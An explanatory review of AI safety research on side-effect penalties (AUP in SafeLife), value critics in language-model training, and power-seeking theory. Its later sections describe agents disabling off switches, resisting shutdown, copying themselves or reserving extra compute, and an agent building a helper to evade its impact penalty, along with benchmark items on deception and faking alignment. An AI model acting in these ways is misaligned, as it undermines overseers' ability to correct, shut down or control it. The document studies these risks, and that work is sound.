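In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much harder test from Conway's Game of Life. The game runs on a grid, where a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. The agent can move and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns reward by growing cells in marked areas or removing red ones.

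Levels also contain green patterns, which give no reward and break easily. The cells around the agent freeze, so it can disrupt a moving pattern by walking past. A side-effect score, hidden from the agent, compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4.

SafeLife has billions of states, too many to give each its own random reward and learn the resulting values. To produce an auxiliary goal, Turner and colleagues instead let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and recorded the screens it saw. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, to reduce each screen to a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward.

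Over the next million steps, the researchers trained a second network to learn Q-values for this reward. They used PPO, a common actor–critic method, and changed its value function to score actions as well as states. They then froze this network and trained the final agent on the penalised reward for 3.9 million steps, gradually raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

They used four tasks. In append-still-easy, the agent grows cells among static green patterns. The append-still task has more green cells, and append-spawn adds "spawners" that produce yellow cells at random. In prune-still-easy, the agent removes red cells. For each task, they generated four sets of eight levels, trained several agents on each set, and tested them on the same levels.

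Two of the four baselines were agents trained without a penalty, one with PPO and the other with DQN, a method that learns Q-values for the task. The third, called Naive, received a penalty for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level. The fourth used AUP with a random weighted sum of the screen's pixels in place of the autoencoder.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, relative to PPO | Reward with AUP | Naive, compared with AUP |
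|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | Above PPO | Also few side effects, less reward |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | Similar to PPO | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still | 63% | Below PPO | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% of PPO | Usually no reward at all |

DQN eventually earned more than AUP on append-still-easy but did very badly on append-spawn.

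The exact percentages are uncertain. In a separate set of runs, the same AUP settings left just over half of PPO's side effects instead of 28%. Turner, in a post about *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, points to large differences between sets of levels and asks how often an unlucky set makes AUP do worse. But even the worst AUP setting in the separate runs caused fewer side effects than PPO, whether agents trained on 8 levels or on a new one every episode.

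### Why one goal might be enough

It was surprising that a single auxiliary goal worked at all. Turner and colleagues suspect that breaking a pattern lowers the optimal value of many goals at once, so almost any one of them could be used to detect the damage. They suggest that this correlation between goals' optimal values might also explain the regularities that Schaul and colleagues found across value functions. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer found the explanation in the submitted version unconvincing, partly because it confused variation in which goal the designer draws with variation in which harmful action the agent takes.

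Suppose the four rooms around the hub have independent random rewards, and an action bolts three of the four doors. The optimal value falls unless the room left open was the best one, so a single random goal reveals the loss 75% of the time. If the action bolts only one door, a single goal reveals the loss 25% of the time, and at least one of five goals reveals it 76% of the time. One goal may therefore be enough to detect broad damage but not narrow damage. This might explain why the crate level needed about five goals and SafeLife only one, though neither paper measured how many goals each kind of damage affects.

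The SafeLife result is also weaker evidence for the correlation than it first appears, because its goals weren't very random. The autoencoder's number helps reconstruct the screen only if it reflects something that varies a lot from screen to screen. If that is roughly the number of living cells in view, breaking green patterns changes the reward directly, whether or not it changes the agent's options.

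The researchers also tried two, four and eight auxiliary rewards and found that more than two worked poorly. But they kept the one-number encoder, so each extra reward was the same number again or a rescaled copy of it. We can't tell from these runs whether several different goals would help.

With larger encoders, each reward was a sum of the encoder's outputs, with random weights between 0 and 1. Since no weight is negative, two such rewards tend to rise together. If the outputs vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between two rewards is about 0.75. Values for these goals could then be correlated just because the rewards are. Larger encoders generally led to more side effects, but the Q-networks also learned these rewards less well. As another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out, the experiment can't separate the effect of encoder size from the effect of poorer learning.

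Using random pixel weights instead of an autoencoder to define an arbitrary goal can work, but not reliably. This version did no better than PPO on prune-still-easy and slightly worse than the main method on append-still. On append-spawn, it matched the main method's reward and cut side effects by 48%. One sentence in the paper calls its performance on append-spawn extremely poor, but the figures and later discussion suggest otherwise.

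*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) reports a later, cleaner test in a gridworld. AUP agents were trained with 20 random auxiliary goals and then scored on 1,000 new ones. Each agent acted for ten steps without knowing the new goal, and was scored as if it then behaved optimally for that goal. The state rewards were independent, so any agreement between goals had to come from the environment.

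In the crate level, the AUP agent beat an ordinary agent on 78% of the new goals. In the pedestrian level, it did so on only 49%, with a median difference just below zero. Turner and colleagues are unsure why the levels differ. The pacing pedestrian may keep changing the state, so that the agent can't stay in the state with the highest reward, much like the agent in the left state of the worked example. Removing the pedestrian could then raise the value for some goals and lower it for others.

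None of these papers compares critics for several unrelated goals in SafeLife. An experimenter could train such critics, break a green pattern and see whether all their scores fall. If they did, the change in one critic's score would be a rough estimate of the change in average optimal value, or in the shared part of a multi-task critic.

### Keeping options or avoiding change

A simpler explanation is that AUP just discourages change. The main test of this was the Naive baseline, which penalizes changed cells. On the three tasks without spawners, it had about as few side effects as AUP, or fewer. Nothing green moves by itself in those levels, so counting changed cells comes close to computing the hidden score. These three tasks therefore give no reason to think that measuring options prevents side effects better than penalizing change.

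AUP's advantage on them was higher reward. An agent trained with AUP received only a small penalty for pushing a crate aside, because it could push the crate back, while the Naive agent was penalized for every displaced crate.

The append-spawn results are stronger evidence against the simpler explanation. The Naive agent wandered erratically, presumably because it was penalized for changes the spawners made. The AUP agent earned more reward than PPO in episodes 67% as long, so it wasn't avoiding side effects by standing still.

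However, Naive differs from AUP in two ways: it counts cells instead of comparing values, and it compares the current state with the start of the level instead of with the result of doing nothing for one step. The second difference can cause failures by itself. In the 2019 gridworlds, a version of AUP that used the starting state for comparison blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. A fairer baseline in SafeLife would count the cells that differ from what one step of doing nothing would produce. Without that baseline, it's hard to know how much of AUP's success on append-spawn comes from the learned values.

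The AUP penalty may also have a benefit unrelated to options. Once the penalty began, agents learned faster than PPO agents had, and Turner and colleagues suggest that it may act as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides learning. This could help explain the high rewards, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the agents left the green patterns alone.

### Penalising gains

The formula takes the absolute value of each change, so it penalizes an agent for gaining options as well as losing them. This is why taking the key to room C incurs a penalty of 0.12 in the example.

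Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli penalised gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the agent will soon be unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch then counts as a large gain, which a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage. In their test, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while one penalised for both didn't. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports the same pattern, but adds that penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes.

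How far ahead the agent compares actions also matters. The successful agent used a model of the environment to look several steps ahead. A version that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch, because doing so immediately seemed to gain only one step of reward over idling for a step and disabling it then. The SafeLife agents also used a one-step comparison, so they might underestimate gains in the same way.

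A learned value for an arbitrary goal can therefore be used to discourage an agent from acquiring options. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly research digest, describes Turner's proposal to penalise only gains and to measure them on the agent's own task instead of auxiliary goals.

In 2022, Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from the AUP penalty, so that the agent was penalized for a rise in average attainable value and rewarded for a fall. This agent followed the same policy as the AUP agent over the ten steps in both levels, although one might expect it to wreck the crate. Turner and colleagues do not explain the result, and it leaves open whether the penalty on losses was what protected the crate.

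### Later criticism and use

A capable agent might find ways around the penalty. The *Alignment Newsletter* summarises an argument by Stuart Armstrong in which the agent builds a helper agent. The helper cancels any gain in the first agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, but works on the real task whenever the first agent does nothing. Rohin Shah comments that the ability to pursue a fixed set of goals is only a proxy for power, and that it fails when an agent can give up its ability to pursue those goals but keep its ability to pursue its own. SafeLife agents can't build helpers, so the experiments don't test this workaround.

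Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe problems that can arise even without a cunning agent in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for a car on a motorway. In a chaotic environment, almost any action has large effects, so a high λ may stop the agent from acting while a low one lets real harm through. In SafeLife, agents did stop moving altogether when the final λ went well above 0.5. Turner (2022) acknowledges in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the work doesn't offer a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

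More recent work uses the same form of penalty, but not always with learned values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks a version of the penalty fourth among five objectives for an agent that accepts correction. The one-step version measures how much the agent's action changes the expected auxiliary utility of the state itself, without forecasting what the agent could achieve later. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models. If either version succeeded, we would therefore learn little about whether learned values measure options.

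*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own future options. If a robot already carries the key to a door, locking the door delays the robot by at most one step, so the penalty is tiny even if everyone else loses access to the room.

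## Language models: value heads, training without a critic, and the OLMo-3 checkpoints

Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, usually after a model has learned to predict text. Some methods train a critic, but many of the best-known recent ones don't, which changes where a preference for states with many options could come from.

### What a critic scores in a text

Bista describes the 2022 training of InstructGPT, in which the language model is the policy and the reward comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. The critic in this kind of training is often a value head, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as an extra copy of the language model that predicts the return at each token (a word or part of a word). The return usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

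*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process for mathematics problems. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action adds the next piece of text, and the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the value of a partial answer is the chance that the model will finish it correctly.

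For a language model, the options that matter are the different routes to a correct answer that the model might actually take. Counting all reachable outcomes is of little use, because any token can follow any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and room for 1,000 more tokens, every partial answer has the same empowerment, about 16,600 bits.

Suppose this model can try three methods on a problem, each with an independent 40% chance of working. An opening that commits to one method is worth 0.4. An opening that leaves all three available is worth 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78 if the model detects when a method fails and tries the next. If it can't detect failures, the other two methods don't help and the opening is still worth 0.4.

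The prompt usually reveals the task, so a language-model critic is largely task-conditioned and rarely needs to average over tasks. Other things stay hidden, such as a grader's standards or what a user will ask next. Options are more concrete in agent tasks, where an agent can, for example, delete a file or keep it. *Odysseus* (2026) trains a game-playing agent's critic to score the situation at each turn instead of at each token, which makes it much more like the critics used in mazes and video games.

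### How well these critics follow value

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared a critic's scores with measured success rates. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems using PPO. To measure success rates, they took 64 answers and had the model finish each one 128 to 256 times from each of 19 points. The success rate often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's score hardly moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. They call this problem value flattening. The critic still became better during training at telling successful answers from failed ones.

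One cause they propose is that every token in an answer has the same training target, the final reward R. If the critic's scores are v₁ to v_T, with mean v̄, its average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The second part penalises any variation within the answer. If a critic scores the two halves of a successful answer at 0.2 and 0.8, its error is 0.34, compared with 0.25 if it scores both at 0.5. Over enough answers, the true success rates still give the lowest error, because the best score for any state is its mean return. So this penalty should cause flattening only when data, training time or the network's capacity is limited. The other proposed cause is that neighbouring states share almost all their text, so training repeats nearly the same update many times.

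When Li and colleagues trained the critic at only three or four well-spaced points per answer, its error fell by 36% at 30% of the way through the answer, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The model's average accuracy in mathematics rose from 37.6% to 45.6%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 48.5% to 50.5%. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) address the same failure by building each score as a running sum of changes. They report gains over PPO of 7.0 and 8.4 points on models of these two sizes.

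Flattening could also hide an option premium, since a critic that scores neighbouring states too similarly will understate any difference in value that comes from their options. Flattening also occurs outside text. In FrozenLake, a grid game with a goal and holes to avoid, critics' scores became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

Shan and colleagues tested whether a critic could pick the best next step from several candidates. An ordinary critic picked the best of two 60% of the time and the best of eight 20%, where guessing would give 50% and 12.5%. Its accuracy in predicting value did not improve reliably as its size increased from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. A critic that wrote out its reasoning before giving a score did better, picking the best of two 71% of the time and the best of eight 33%.

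None of these papers tests whether critics give higher scores to partial answers with more ways to succeed. A researcher could test this by finishing each partial answer many times, as Li and colleagues did, and finding two for the same problem with equal success rates, where one succeeds by a single method and the other by several. An accurate critic would score the two equally, so a consistently higher score for the second would suggest that its scores reward having options beyond the reward those options bring.

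### Comparing answers instead of training a critic

According to Shan and colleagues, PPO-style methods have fallen out of favour because an accurate critic is difficult and expensive to train for a large language model. A popular replacement is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward r_i is compared with the rest of the group:

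$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every token in a correct answer more likely and every token in a wrong answer less likely, even the tokens in its good steps. If all eight answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

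In GRPO, the group's mean reward is an estimate of the value of only one state, the prompt before any of the answer is written, and not of partial answers. GiGPO, one of three methods compared in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), also judges individual steps in agent tasks. It does this by using states that recur across attempts, still without a value network.

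Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to keep the critic. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces PPO's failures on long reasoning partly to critics that start biased, and trains the critic on a fixed policy before the main training. *VAPO* (2025), a recipe for reasoning models, does the same, as does *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces. *VAPO* also recommends training the critic on full returns, which avoids the kind of error TD(0) made at the passage.

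*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, describes a version of GRPO with no critic. For its V4 models, released in April 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) used GRPO to train separate experts for different domains, then combined them into one model. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also drops GRPO's group of answers per prompt. It generates one answer per prompt and subtracts the average reward of the whole batch from that answer's reward. The paper notes that a learned value model could still assign credit more precisely across the turns of a long task.

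### A preference for options without a critic

Without a critic, any preference for options has to arise in the policy itself. Rewards can produce one even though no value function scores the states with many options. Suppose a coding agent makes a backup in half of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those attempts but only 40% of the others. Before division by the standard deviation, attempts with a backup score 0.1 above the group mean on average and the others 0.1 below, so training makes backups more common.

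Removing the critic removes one source of error. A critic that overvalued backups could reinforce making them even when they didn't improve the final result. With GRPO, that reinforcement has to come from the final results. But the policy could still learn a habit of making backups and keep making them where they are useless, like the agent that collected surplus keys.

A model trained without a critic may also contain information about value. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports recovering such information from a policy's internal states, across several domains and model sizes, and uses it in place of a separate critic's estimates. As with the move maps inside AlphaZero, this does not show that the model uses the information when it generates text.

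### Instrumental behaviour across the OLMo-3 checkpoints

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for these tendencies in the behaviour of a model trained without a critic, in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*.

Alparslan and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model with 7 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. Its developers first trained it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and finally with reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the model after SFT, after DPO, at 13 points during reinforcement learning and at the end.

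Each checkpoint answered the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark whose six parts cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one prompt, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and it has to say how it would handle this, including any steps that people might not notice. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

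| Checkpoint | Answers counted, out of 76 | Rate | 95% interval | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 0.303 |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 0.387 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% | 0.376 |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 0.420 |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 0.388 |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 0.287 |
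| Final | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 0.224 |

DPO raised the rate from 25.0% to 38.2%. During reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 46.1% near step 200, then fell to 11.8%. The rise to 46.1% could easily be noise, because it is a difference of only six answers, the rate was back at 38.2% by step 275, and the average score had gone up by only 0.033.

The later fall is much larger, and the intervals for the DPO and final checkpoints don't overlap. Alparslan and colleagues tested the smaller drop from SFT to the final checkpoint. Between those two checkpoints, thirteen prompts stopped producing instrumental behaviour and three started. For the drop in scores, the paper's abstract gives a paired t-test p-value of 0.015 and the main text gives 0.009, though both are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

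A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same answers. It agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of them at step 200 and 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues take this as a sign that the final answers are easier to classify, but Gemini may instead have found almost no instrumental behaviour at any stage. A judge that never found any would agree with GPT-4o on 75% of the SFT answers and 67 of the 76 final answers (88%), which matches the reported agreement at both stages. The average gap between the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score, at 0.303 after SFT and 0.224 at the end, so Gemini seems to have scored nearly everything close to zero. If so, the evidence for the decline comes from GPT-4o alone.

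They also checked whether prompt wording explained the pattern. Harmful wording and two other framing features accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores. Removing a pattern associated with harmful wording left the average at every checkpoint unchanged to three decimals. This second check may be uninformative, because the averages would automatically stay the same if they had centred the scores first.

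The length limit is a bigger concern. Answers in the test stopped at 1,024 tokens, while *Olmo 3* reports that the reasoning models' answers during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000. GPT-4o may often have judged only the start of a model's reasoning, before the model reached a plan. If later checkpoints took more tokens to reach a plan, the rate would fall even if the plans stayed the same.

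Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking answers to mathematics and coding problems does little to encourage a model to seek resources or avoid shutdown, and that limits on how far training can move the model may also matter. The training details complicate both explanations. OLMo-3's reinforcement learning had no penalty for drifting from the earlier model, and about a fifth of its roughly 105,000 prompts were general chat, which a language model graded for quality. That grader may have marked down manipulative answers, in which case the decline would have little to do with the mathematics and code.

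In a preliminary test of the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% (27 answers) after SFT to 22.4% (17 answers) at the end. There are no results for the stages in between, so it's unclear whether the rate rose first or whether reinforcement learning caused the drop.

All these figures measure what the model writes about invented situations. They don't measure a value function, and OLMo-3's training didn't produce one. Only some of the benchmark concerns keeping options open, most clearly the parts on shutdown and self-copying, and the paper doesn't report rates for each part. A researcher could train a value head on each released checkpoint without changing the policy, then use it in simulated agent tasks to score pairs of situations that differ only in whether the agent can keep running after the task is finished. An accurate value head would score both the same, because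 running longer would earn no further reward.

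## Whether a high value for options makes a trained agent seek power

A critic that scores states with many options highly does not by itself make an agent seek power. The actor must also learn to head for those states, keep doing so in situations unlike its training, and do so strongly enough to resist shutdown or take resources from people. Each of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Theorists have mostly studied the later steps by counting possible goals, without asking whether the agent has a critic.

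### From the critic's score to the actor's moves

As with the coding agent's backups, an accurate high score doesn't make the agent favour the option-rich state any more than training on final results would. The critic makes a difference only when it scores the options above the reward they bring.

How much such an error affects the actor depends on the training signal. Suppose the critic scores one state too high by b and every other state correctly. Under one-step TD, a move into that state gets an undeserved bonus of γb. Many programs instead blend TD errors over several steps with a weight λ. The inflated score lowers the next step's TD error, which cancels a fraction λ of the bonus and leaves γ(1 − λ)b. With γ close to 1, the remaining bonus is about b at λ = 0, b/20 at λ = 0.95 and zero at λ = 1.

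The error more directly affects an agent that plans with its critic. Newt, for example, uses its critic to score the state at the end of each short plan, so it can choose a plan because the critic overvalues that state.

### Retargetable decision-makers

The earlier theorems concerned agents that act optimally, which trained agents rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. In its example, Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, or survive and end up with either an apple or a cherry. A decision procedure takes a parameter, such as the utility of each outcome, and returns a probability for each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if some reshuffling of the parameter turns every setting that makes death more likely than survival into one that makes survival more likely.

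Let the utilities be 10, 5 and 0, which gives six ways to assign them. An agent that picks the best outcome dies in the two assignments where death is worth 10. Swapping death's utility with the apple's, or with the cherry's, makes the agent survive. The same count works for much worse decision-makers:

| Decision procedure | Assignments, out of 6, that make death more likely than survival | Average chance of death |
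|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 2 | 1/3 |
| Picks the worst outcome | 2 | 1/3 |
| Picks the best 60% of the time, the second best 30% and the worst 10% | 2 | 1/3 |
| Picks at random | 0 | 1/3 |
| Always picks death | 6 | 1 |

Only the last procedure isn't retargetable, because changing the utilities doesn't affect it. For the others, most utility settings favour survival because it covers two outcomes and death covers one. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if n reshufflings each redirect a procedure from death to survival, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then at least n settings favour survival for every one that favours death.

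The random agent also meets the condition, although it has no preference for staying alive. The theorem therefore describes what agents tend to do across settings and does not imply that they have a motive for doing it.

The result also depends on what the reshuffling acts on. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has five first moves. If a procedure can be retargeted among moves, most settings make it choose something other than "down", even where "down" is the only move that keeps it alive. If it can be retargeted among final outcomes, most settings make it go down and live. Turner and Tadepalli accept that retargetability among moves is less worrying, but add that it is less useful.

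A learning agent's retargetability depends on its skill. DQN never learns to leave the first room of the game, so no choice of reward can send it elsewhere. Suppose a better explorer can also reach the next three rooms, which contain a sword, and that each item it holds at the end gives a separate positive reward. If this agent stays in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two rewards would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will more often produce agents that seek power. It seems plausible that better training will make agents more able to seek power. But how often they use that ability depends on which rewards people choose and what agents learn from them, and the theorem doesn't cover either.

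### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to include training in the argument. They assume the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward for each state. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the agent's trained behaviour is optimal in all the states it visited during training. In CoinRun, this set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They also assume the agent learns a goal drawn at random from this set.

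The agent now enters a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it can revisit indefinitely. It visited none of these states in training, so rearranging their rewards in any way gives another goal that fits its training behaviour equally well.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.9 once for entering the shutdown state and 0.1 each time it enters a certain room. With γ = 0.9, entering the room every other step amounts to about 5.26 discounted visits, worth 0.53 in total, so the agent prefers shutdown. If we swap the two rewards, the room is worth 4.74 and shutdown 0.1, so the agent avoids shutdown. Swapping rewards in this way turns each goal that favours shutdown into n different goals that favour avoiding it, one for each of the n states the agent can revisit often enough. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% with nine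 such states.

One important assumption in Krakovna and Kramar's argument is that rewards are never negative. An agent that expects only negative rewards prefers to end the episode, however those rewards are arranged. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of −0.2 once and the room gives −0.1 per visit. The agent prefers shutdown, with a total of −0.2 against −0.53 for the room. After the two rewards are swapped, it still prefers shutdown, with −0.1 against −1.05.

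The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is harder to accept. If each unseen state's reward can take any value, a million training episodes in which the agent accepted shutdown would not change the 90% figure for a new state. But neural networks respond to new states based on the features they share with old ones.

Turner made a similar objection using the mouse that learned to look for cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese moves, most reward functions compatible with the mouse's training would send it to neither the corner nor the cheese, so drawing one of them at random would have predicted trained mice's behaviour poorly. Krakovna replied that the set of compatible reward functions can predict power-seeking even if it can't predict behaviour in general. She also agreed that the agent doesn't need to store a reward function, as long as it behaves as if it were maximising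 one. These replies clarify the theorem, but they give no reason to think that training resembles a random draw.

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's broader objection to counting arguments. If a network is trained on some of the possible additions of two four-digit numbers, nearly all functions that fit the training examples give wrong answers elsewhere, and one picked at random would get an unseen sum right about once in 20,000 tries. Trained networks nevertheless learn to add. So we can infer little about how often training produces a property from the number of functions that have it. The essay mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will secretly scheme, but in a footnote Turner also calls the two theorem papers "irrelevant counting arguments".

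Turner attached a similar warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying the post could harm the intuitions of readers who think of reward as what a trained agent wants. In Turner's view, reward mainly controls how strongly training reinforces each action. Training on a reward function is not guaranteed to produce an optimal policy for it.

Defenders of counting can answer that one should count the settings of a network's weights that produce each behaviour, so that behaviours produced by more settings count for more. Turner agrees that this would be closer to the right quantity, but points out that nobody knows how to measure it for future systems. The addition example therefore undermines the 90% as a forecast, but it doesn't show that trained agents will accept shutdown. If staying active came before nearly every reward in training, a network that generalises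 from familiar features could learn to avoid shutdown without any random draw.

### Power for its own sake

Turner has since proposed a different route to power-seeking, which involves no counting and doesn't assume that the agent maximises a reward function. The premises are:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce behaviours that complete tasks reliably, and the behaviours will generalise.
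3. Many tasks involve gaining power, for example money, computing hardware or access.
4. The systems will complete those tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce power-seeking actions again and again.
6. The circuits it strengthens may come to favour power for the system's own sake, and not only for the user's task.

On this argument, such a system may seek power for itself when it can. In a mild case, it might reserve a little extra computing time for an experiment as a precaution. In a serious one, it might run a copy of itself elsewhere in case something happened to the original. Neither requires a secret long-term plan, and the system might otherwise care about people. Turner compares this to flattery in chatbots, where training may produce a general tendency to agree if agreeing with users earns approval across many tasks.

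Developers already build agents much as the first two premises describe. Whether the third holds depends heavily on the agent's task. Running a business requires money and access, while fixing a bug usually requires neither. OLMo-3 gave instrumental answers less often as reinforcement learning progressed, but gaining power would seldom have helped with its training tasks, so the result hardly tests this argument.

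The argument depends mostly on premise 6, and a small example shows why it might hold. Suppose an agent faces 100 kinds of task, and acquiring extra computing time raises its return by 0.2 on 80 of them and lowers it by 0.05 on the other 20. Always acquiring it raises the average return by 0.15, while acquiring it only where it helps raises the average by 0.16. Training therefore strongly favours the habit of acquiring it but only weakly favours learning the exceptions, just as it only weakly favoured leaving surplus keys alone.

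Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes two mechanisms that could lead a trained agent to seek power. Training may reinforce widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances, which would favour a general habit of gaining power. Reasoning that is never used in training may also be lost. An agent that never meets a task where power is useless doesn't need to check whether power would help, so it may lose that check. But agents that often meet such tasks in training would need the check, so they could keep it and avoid seeking power out of habit.

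Critics have questioned whether "intrinsic" power-seeking is anything new. They argue that a sensible agent with many possible tasks ahead of it should keep some savings and buy some insurance, even if it can't say what they are for, and that Turner has merely described instrumental behaviour that has become automatic. Turner replies that the agent would seek power without any larger plan that calls for it. The two kinds of agent can behave identically in training, but they should behave differently when they know that no further task is coming. Savings then have no use, so an agent that was only prudent would stop adding to them.

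Turner predicts that agents will be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and that they will seek power outside their training situations in ways that don't fit a larger plan. The key-collecting agents behaved roughly as the second prediction describes, but a simple habit could explain their behavior, and a key in a video game gives very little power. Rewarding good outcomes alone can't remove the problem, because an agent that seeks power for the user's task and one that seeks it for itself may take the same actions. Turner suggests looking for training signals in the network's internal activity. An easier first attempt would be to add more tasks in which extra power is useless or harmful to performance.

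### How much power, and at whose expense

An agent that values power might value it only slightly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

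Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, a small bonus for a spare key in a critic's scores could justify a long detour, but not giving up half of the reward in a level. An argument that power-seeking will lead to catastrophe has to show that the agent values power highly compared with everything else it cares about.

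One of Thorstad's three criticisms of the theorem on optimal policies by Turner and colleagues is that it supports a different premise from the one the argument depends on. The theorem implies that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which would explain why an agent already trying to disempower humanity is hard to stop, but it doesn't show that agents would try to do so. To fill this gap, Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's reply that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

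Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that agents don't always have to compete for power. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent can secure its preferred outcome only if the others can't prevent it. This is a reason to expect some conflict over power, though not to expect that it would end in catastrophe. Tarsney leaves the formal analysis to future work.

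Thorstad also argues that the threat would be easy to remove if the counting argument were right. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. In the gridworld with eleven states, avoiding shutdown was optimal for 10/11 of reward functions. If 90 linked states replace the shutdown state, and the agent can stay in any of them, avoiding Dreamland is optimal for only 1/10, so most agents would enter it.

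Defenders can say that a capable agent would see that all 90 states amount to shutdown and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this response, but notes that it abandons the counting that produced the original result. A better defence is to stop counting states and point to ordinary tasks such as making coffee, which give no further reward after shutdown. They give none in Dreamland either, so a critic trained on one of these tasks should assign zero value to both shutdown and Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. The incentive to avoid shutdown then remains only for tasks that keep giving reward while the agent runs.

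Thorstad's last criticism is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice. But the person isn't just lucky not to be a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning made those 18 assignments unlikely. Adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make assignments that favor crime any more likely.

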